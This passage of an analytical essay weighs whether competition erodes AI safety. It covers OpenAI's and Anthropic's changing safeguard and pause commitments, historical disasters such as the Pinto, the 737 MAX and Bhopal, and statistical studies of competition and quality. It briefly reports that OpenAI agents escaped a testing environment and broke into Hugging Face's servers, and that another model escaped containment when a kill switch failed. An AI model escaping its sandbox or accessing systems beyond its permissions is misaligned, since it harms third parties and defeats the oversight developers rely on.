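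The reasoning resembles Tan's model and has the same limit. It applies to cyberattack help that a criminal can already get from a rival's model, but not to the danger that OpenAI's own systems might escape the company's control.

The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but does not show that it has done so. It does let OpenAI set its safeguards by reference to the least careful of the leading developers. If several companies had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to a level somewhat above the weakest, and the least careful company could then lower its own further. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

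### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first policy of its kind, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the protections for the next level were not ready, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, delay their release, or both.

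Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not provide immediately. These protections guard against misuse of the model for weapons and against theft of its weights (the numbers it learns in training) by anyone less capable than a sophisticated state attacker. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

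Under a footnote in the second version of its safety policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund recount that the exception was much narrower in 2023, when it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

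Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping ASL-3 protections. The old policy required security strong enough to stop most state hackers once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new version makes this a recommendation to the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

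In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, and every three to six months it issues a report on the overall risk from its models. If it considers industry-wide risk high and defends its decision to continue partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs. If that defence is a major reason for the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's policy.

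Duties to delay survive in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes | Delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close** | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
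| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has contained the risk** | To match or exceed their precautions | Yes, until it does |
| **A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The table does not include a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation, which is the one the race models describe.

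A conditional promise can still help. Suppose A, in the two-firm example, could credibly promise to be careful if B was careful and fast if B was fast. B would then get 5 for care and 2 for speed, so it would choose care. This works only if A can see what B is doing and B believes the promise, even though A would still gain by breaking it. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

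### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint, but only if all developers exercised it. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

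Even if rivals are careless, the argument succeeds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier, through its research or its example, reduces the danger by more than its models increase it, both directly and by making rivals hurry. Gan's model gives some reason for doubt, because when one developer in it slowed down a lot, its rivals slowed too and the danger fell. But all the developers in the model devote the same share of computing power to safety, so it cannot represent the outcome Anthropic fears most, in which the careful developer drops out and leaves the field to the others. Anthropic also earns billions of dollars by staying at the frontier, which gives it an interest in finding the argument convincing.

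Competition was one of several reasons for the rewrite. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a pass was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The research institute RAND says its strictest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" for anyone to meet.

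Anthropic would face that last obstacle even without rivals, but it could then wait until the security became possible, so competition still matters to the decision. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections by itself in May 2025, at a cost it considers reasonable. In February it kept those protections but weakened a promise about later, more dangerous models. This is the best-documented effect of competition on safety at a leading developer, because the company names its rivals' conduct as a reason, but it is not evidence that Anthropic reduced the protections around the models it was selling.

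Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that its models were dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, which it had already introduced, and to document a case that it had contained the risk of its models pursuing the wrong goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause.

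Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own promises without disclosing more in return, and that Anthropic still assesses itself. They also say that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it. But they think the company had only three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind; keep the promise and use the exit, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added; or drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer.

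Their preference rests partly on a belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If they are right, the rewrite reduced safety only slightly and made the policy more honest, but the earlier promise was also weaker than many people had thought. They note that Anthropic had failed to correct this misunderstanding. Some critics reply that the old text plainly committed the company to pause, and that replacing a promise that had a narrow exception with one that depends on rivals is a large change, regardless of what the footnotes allowed.

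Later versions changed less. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but the choice remains its own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

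Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", which affects when its duties to delay begin. Under version 3.4, the label applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also applies if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If progress were steady or slowing, the second test would not be met, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would be without them. A developer could therefore automate much of its research, as Anthropic is doing, and stay below the threshold for some time.

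### Models that developers held back

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download. He did so to allow more safety tests, while Chinese competitors were releasing such models. OpenAI released the model in August.

A more costly delay followed in the summer of 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a different model, Astra. OpenAI defines a model with such abilities as one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's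 development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI went further on 18 August, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited both the break-in and the Astra results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

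刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives OpenAI's estimate that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI still stopped some of its training, whereas a trailing company in the simplest race models would speed up.

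The pause is real counter-evidence, but it came after an accident that made headlines, which raised the harm OpenAI could expect from another one (*h* in the two-firm example). The pause was also short. Altman still expected new models soon and thought the delay would affect only more distant releases. Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Astra's users were straining OpenAI's computing capacity. Outsiders could not check whether the safeguards had become adequate in that time. 刘 reports that some sceptics suspected safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly.

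TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped its restricted environment. Altman had already told staff at a meeting about the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui. His interest in a joint pause suggests that he, like Anthropic's leaders, saw a disadvantage in pausing alone for long.

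### The disputes of autumn 2026

Several former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said the companies were not being careful enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Former employees have inside knowledge, but those who leave in protest may not be typical of the staff who stay.

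In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

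Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' open letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. They fear the affair has discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

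The public evidence does not show which account is right, but competition may have played a part even if OpenAI's is. An outside evaluator needs to know how a company's systems work and fail, and some of that knowledge would be useful to a rival. When competition is closer, a company has more to lose from sharing it, and a dispute about safety can more easily become one about secrecy.

In November the Center for AI Safety, which published the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its decision in February to drop the promise to pause. The signatures show support for the criticism but are not new evidence about Anthropic's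 conduct. Anthropic had already argued in its policy that the world could be more dangerous if it alone stopped. Assessing that defence requires knowing how its rivals would respond, and no leading developer has stopped for long enough to find out.

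## Three industrial disasters blamed on competition

AI developers have competed for only a few years and have not yet caused an industrial disaster, so Hendrycks and colleagues look to older industries. In the Pinto, Boeing and Bhopal cases, a company under commercial pressure neglected safety, and people died. The evidence that the company would have taken more care without rivals is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

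### The Ford Pinto

During the 1960s, small imported cars, above all Volkswagens, won a growing share of American sales. Ford responded with the Pinto, designed to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Ford developed it in about 25 months instead of the usual three and a half years, and put it on sale in September 1970. The fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush and puncture it.

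In 1972 a car hit a stalled Ford Pinto on a California freeway. The fire killed the Pinto's driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded $127.8 million in damages, including $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1981. It found that prototypes had leaked fuel in Ford's own crash tests, that remedies would have cost between about $2 and $15 a car, and that the rushed schedule had let styling determine the engineering. Indiana also prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in another Pinto, but the jury acquitted the company. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about that trial in 1980, lists "undue haste" among the accusations against Ford.

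The case is well known largely because of an internal memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to fix the car because a cost-benefit analysis found the changes unprofitable. In the calculation, which the article also printed, an $11 change to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths (valued at $200,000 each), 180 serious burns ($67,000 each) and the loss of 2,100 vehicles ($700 each), for a total benefit of $49.5 million. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, reproduces the figures and adds: "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto."

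In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz argued, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, that this story was largely wrong. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale, to oppose a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering. The rule concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and the heading on the magazine's own copy mentions the rollover test. The 12.5 million vehicles included all manufacturers' vehicles, not just Ford's. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA, and the memo counted losses to society, not Ford's likely legal bills.

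So the memo counts the harm to others in full, at the official price, rather than ignoring it. The result depends heavily on that price. With the other figures unchanged, the rollover change would have been worth making if a death had been valued at about $690,000. A less famous company report, from April 1971, is more damaging to Ford. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit protective liners or covers to fuel tanks, in the Pinto and other models, to save $20.9 million. The appeal court treated the report as evidence that Ford's managers had put cost first.

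Schwartz also reported that in 1975 and 1976 Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9% of the fatal accidents with fire. Their overall death rate was close to that of other American subcompacts and better than the Volkswagen Beetle's. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) reports a similar judgement by the writer Malcolm Gladwell. But the Pinto did worse than its class in fatal fires after rear-end collisions. NHTSA had identified 27 deaths in such fires, far fewer than the 500 or more that *Pinto Madness* had estimated. The essayist Gaynell Gavin objects that the comparable Toyota Corolla and Volkswagen Rabbit did not readily catch fire when hit from behind. Both sides can be right, because fires cause so small a share of road deaths that a car can be unusually dangerous in rear-end collisions and still have an ordinary overall death rate.

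Ford's ordinary record shows that it was not much more reckless than its rivals, but competition could still have made cars less safe across the industry, which would also leave rival cars with similar death rates. Ford was also not the only carmaker to put a price on deaths. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) covers comparable controversies at Chrysler and General Motors.

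Competition explains the Pinto's schedule and probably the strict limit on its price, but it explains less well why Ford left the tank alone for years after the rush was over. Saving a few dollars a car would tempt a monopolist too, particularly if buyers don't ask about fuel tanks. Lee Iacocca, the Ford executive behind the Pinto, reportedly liked to say that "safety doesn't sell". The United States had no standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions until the 1977 model year. When NHTSA introduced one, it applied to every manufacturer at once, and Ford improved the Pinto to meet it.

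### The Boeing 737 MAX

The role of a rival is much better documented at Boeing. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed all 346 people on board. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010 Boeing's chief competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. The following month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. In the spring, the chief executive of American Airlines called his counterpart at Boeing. American had bought only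 from Boeing for more than ten years, but it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By July Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737. American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, but it also promised to buy 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with the new engines. One industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so the new engines were too large to hang in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions and put the plane at risk of stalling. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only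 one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing had agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of each plane it sold to Southwest Airlines if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. With Southwest's 200 firm orders and 191 options, that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traces several decisions to the goal of avoiding such training:

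- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- The same year, managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. (The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

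The FAA might have caught these problems, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. One of them asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. At least four knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would take four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the authorised employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

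Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, after MCAS had pushed its nose down more than 20 times. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019.

The accident investigators also found other causes. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including a miscalibrated second-hand sensor and the previous crew's failure to record all the problems on their flight. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, published in 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part but complained that the report included too little about the crew's performance. But maintenance and cockpit mistakes are common enough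 that an aircraft has to be able to survive them, and this one depended on a single exposed sensor.

Without the A320neo, Boeing would very likely not have updated the 737 in 2011, but that doesn't show that competition made the update unsafe. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. Boeing could have made MCAS compare both sensors, as it did after the crashes. Current and former employees told the committee that the trouble had started with Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which financial priorities gradually displaced engineering ones. Boeing also had the money for testing. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft.

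Boeing's choices also hurt the company badly. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, and even a one-in-forty chance of losing that much outweighs a saving of $400 million. A company facing such an expected loss in the two-firm example would test its product, but companies in that example know the size of the risk. At Boeing, the engineer who approved the 2016 redesign told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Pressure over cost and schedule seems to have kept bad news from the people who needed it. If so, competition can lead a company to take risks against its own interest, and the threat of lawsuits or lost customers will not reliably prevent this, because managers respond only to dangers they know about.

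### Bhopal

The deadliest of the three disasters has the weakest connection to competition. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of gas, mostly methyl isocyanate, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal after water entered a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. The gas killed thousands of people, and the Indian government later counted more than half a million injuries. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant.

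Several safety systems were out of action that night. Managers had shut down the refrigeration system, which would have slowed the reaction by keeping the chemical cold. The scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, was on standby, and the flare tower, which burned it off, was awaiting repairs. The plant had also cut maintenance and training and roughly halved the crew in the unit that handled the chemical. Union Carbide engineers had inspected the site in 1982 and warned of dozens of hazards.

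The cuts followed years of poor sales. The plant could make about 5,000 tonnes of pesticide a year, but in 1983 it made around a third of that. Drought and debt had left farmers with little to spend, and other producers sold cheaper pesticides. By 1984 the owners were preparing to sell or dismantle the plant.

Competition therefore contributed to the losses at Bhopal, but nobody there was racing to be first with a product. Even a company with no competitors would be tempted to stop maintaining a factory it meant to close, because it would have little time to benefit from the repairs. The race models do not describe this kind of neglect of a failing plant. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that is running out of money while the public still uses its models.

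Union Carbide blames sabotage. In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy the company had hired, argued that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose. He relied on interviews with staff, the missing gauge and signs that workers had altered the logs. He also argued that water from pipe-washing nearby could not have reached the tank, because it would have had to pass closed valves and fill pipework that investigators later found dry. Indian government scientists had considered the washing a likely source, since nobody had inserted the metal discs that should have sealed off the pipes. Critics say that Union Carbide never publicly named the saboteur and had a strong financial interest in the theory.

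Sabotage would explain how the water got in, but not why the refrigeration was off or the flare tower was out of use. Union Carbide's defenders reply that the scrubber, even when running, could not have coped with such a large reaction. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each person killed or injured. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the managers of causing death by negligence.

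### From three disasters to a general claim

In all three cases, the company was under market pressure to meet a target that safety work could make harder to meet. Ford had to meet a launch date and a price, Boeing had to keep its customers from buying Airbus planes, and the Bhopal plant had to reduce its losses. Most of the physical harm fell on people who had no part in the decisions, and the residents of Bhopal were not even customers.

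Regulators were also weak in each case. NHTSA had no rule on rear-end fuel leaks when Ford designed the Pinto, and the FAA depended on Boeing's own staff. *The New York Times* reported after the Bhopal leak that the state had 15 inspectors for more than 8,000 factories. Commercial pressure and weak regulation occurred together in all three cases, so these cases don't show how much each contributed. With a stricter regulator, the same pressure might have caused a delayed launch at worst.

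The three disasters also cannot show how often competition makes companies careless, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their outcomes. Almost every company has competitors, so almost any corporate disaster will have happened at a company that faced competition. Suppose 1,000 products come from fiercely competitive industries and 1,000 from monopolies, and five in each group cause a disaster. Competition then makes no difference to safety, but someone who looked only at disasters in the first group would find five that seem to show competition is dangerous.

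A fair comparison would also include products that companies rushed out without causing harm, and disasters at organisations with no commercial rivals. Two such disasters happened in 1986. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a tight schedule, over engineers' objections, and it broke apart, killing its crew of seven. A reactor at the Soviet state's Chernobyl plant exploded while operators were hurrying to finish a delayed test. Deadlines can evidently override caution even without a competitor. Flying also became much safer during decades when airlines and aircraft makers were competing.

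## What statistical studies find about competition and safety

A few disasters are not enough for a fair comparison, so economists have tried to make one using records on hundreds or thousands of similar organisations, checking whether quality differs between those with many rivals and those with few. Competition lowered quality in some markets, and did no harm or helped in others. None of these studies covers AI developers, and they mostly count everyday failures because catastrophes are too rare to analyse statistically. But the markets where competition did harm differ from the others in ways that researchers can also look for in the AI industry.

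### Where competition lowered quality

The closest parallel to a race between AI developers comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analysed 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each entry on objective measures, such as how well the proposed structure fits the experimental data.

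The researchers first predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein comes from. They then compared structures near the top of that ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). The high-ranked structures were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

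Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve, rather than because of competition. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Researchers in these consortia have less reason to worry about coming second. The quality of their structures was about the same as everyone else's for unimportant proteins. It was lower for important ones, but the decline was 0.4 standard deviations smaller than other researchers'. Hill and Stein treat this difference as their best estimate of competition's effect, and a cautious one, since the consortia may also care a little about being first.

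Structures that turned out to have been in a race were hardly worse than the rest, which fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein answer that scientists react to the rivals they fear, while the archive shows only the rivals who existed. Their survey experiment gives this explanation some support. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some at random that another team was probably working on it and others that nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. However, they planned to skip few checks, and their average score for care was only 3.4% lower. The answers were also hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey.

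Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The harm was mostly wasted money, but it would be more lasting in a race whose mistakes nobody could repair.

In New York's market for vehicle emissions tests, customers wanted a lower standard. The state licenses private garages to test cars and restricts what they can charge. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can win loyal customers, and their repair work, by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency increased with each additional competitor,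 up to the sixth. New garages became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did.

Bennett and colleagues had to infer cheating from pass rates, which could also be higher in areas with many garages because the cars there are cleaner. They consider this very unlikely, partly because competition increased leniency significantly more for older cars, whose results are easier to manipulate. Differences in the cars alone would not easily explain that pattern. New York tests cars built before 1996 at the tailpipe, and a mechanic can fake the result by, for instance, testing a cleaner car instead. Newer cars have an onboard computer that records faults.

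English hospitals provide a third case. In 1991 the National Health Service made its hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities. The government promoted this competition until 1995, then played it down, and after 1997 discouraged it. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used these shifts to compare hospitals that had many others within 30 minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. Where competition was stronger, more heart attack patients died, but waiting times were shorter.

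Hospitals at that time competed mainly on price, and buyers could see waiting times but had little information about the quality of treatment. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals under pressure improved what buyers could see and neglected other things. The difference in deaths was small, and it may partly reflect differences between patients that the records miss, since hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities.

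### Where it did no harm or helped

In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. Patients could now choose between several hospitals and had better information about each, and hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) studied about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007 in *Death by Market Power*. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change at hospitals with many rivals to the change at hospitals with few, so that permanent differences between hospitals cancelled out.

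The study measured market concentration by squaring each hospital's share of an area's patients and adding up the squares. A single hospital that treats everyone scores 1, two equal hospitals score 0.5, and four score 0.25. Before the reform, heart attack patients died more often in less concentrated markets, much as they had in the 1990s, but afterwards they died less often in those markets. A market with 10% lower concentration had a 2.46% lower heart attack death rate, which is about a third of a percentage point given the average rate of 13.2%. Hospital spending did not rise.

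These gains are less certain than the paper's title implies. Gaynor and colleagues had only one year of data from after the reform. The estimated effect for heart attack patients shrank by about 45% when they included hospitals with few of these patients and gave larger hospitals more weight, though it remained statistically significant. The reform reduced average concentration by less than 3%, which they estimate lowered hospital deaths by only about 0.2%. A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British health charity, doubts that routine hospital records can support the conclusion and sees at best a marginal benefit.

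The 2006 reform changed prices, choice and information together, so the comparison with the 1990s cannot show whether fixed prices were what turned harmful competition into helpful competition. The reform also worsened results for some planned operations. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that it led to more emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements at hospitals with more rivals. For a hospital with the average number of rivals, the increase after hip replacements was 0.57 percentage points, compared with a rate of 5.72% before the reform. Heart bypass patients did no better or worse.

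Moscelli and colleagues think this happened because the fixed price did not cover the cost of treatment. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on heart bypasses, so attracting extra patients with better care would have increased their losses. Doctors may also have shifted their effort to emergency care, since the reform reduced deaths from heart attacks and emergency hip fractures. In their data, a hospital's record in emergency care is a poor guide to its record in planned surgery.

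From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices regulators controlled. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups before and after the sales, again with difference-in-differences. If anything, the plants that were sold had fewer malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The plants also generated more electricity.

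Hausman's explanation is that safety and profit largely coincided. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever a safety problem shuts it down. The regulated utilities may have lost less from shutdowns because their prices were based on their costs.

The improvement is in doubt. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-analyses this research, correcting several problems with the data and methods, and finds a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. These studies still provide no evidence that competition made the plants less safe. But that result assumes that common, minor events are a good guide to a reactor's risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

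The safety record of airlines is similar, on a larger scale. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes, and new companies entered the market. Accident rates per flight, which had been falling for decades, were lower in the 1980s than in the 1970s. This is weaker evidence than a difference-in-differences study, because no comparable group of American airlines stayed under the old rules, and better aircraft and navigation would have reduced accidents anyway. Safety regulation also continued, with the FAA still inspecting aircraft and licensing pilots.

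### Profits and the risk of failure

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to go with more accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. If competition lowers profits, it could harm safety at the least profitable companies even while the industry's overall accident rate falls. However, the correlation has other possible explanations. For example, poor management could cause both low profits and accidents.

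Michael Keeley made a related argument about banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). A bank with little competition has good reason to be careful, because it expects years of comfortable profits and would lose them if it failed. Competition reduces those expected profits, so the owners have less to lose. Deposit insurance further encourages risk-taking, because the insurer bears much of the loss if the bank fails. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital, and that investors accepted lower interest on uninsured deposits at these banks, which suggests they thought the banks were safer. But he measured market power by comparing a bank's market value with the recorded value of its assets, and a well-run bank would also score highly on that measure.

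John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). In their model the borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with little competition charges high interest, and borrowers who owe more gamble on riskier projects to pay it back, so more loans fail. Competition lowers interest rates and makes the borrowers more careful. (The AI equivalent would be a business that pays so much for a model that it saves money by checking the model's work less.)

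Their paper is a theoretical argument and does not refute Keeley's data. Both mechanisms can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns on its good loans, income it needs to cover losses on the bad ones. In their model, a few more competitors can make a concentrated market safer, but beyond some point more competition makes banks more likely to fail.

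### How AI developers compare

The table sets out the main differences between the markets, apart from banking, where the evidence is too divided to place.

| Market | What buyers could see or wanted | What firms competed on | Who bore the harm | Quality where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Specialists could look up the quality | Being first | Later researchers | Lower |
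| **New York emissions tests** | Drivers wanted a pass | Leniency, at a restricted price | Everyone who breathes the air | Lower |
| **English hospitals, 1990s** | Buyers saw waiting times but little about treatment | Mainly price | Patients | More heart attack deaths, shorter waits |
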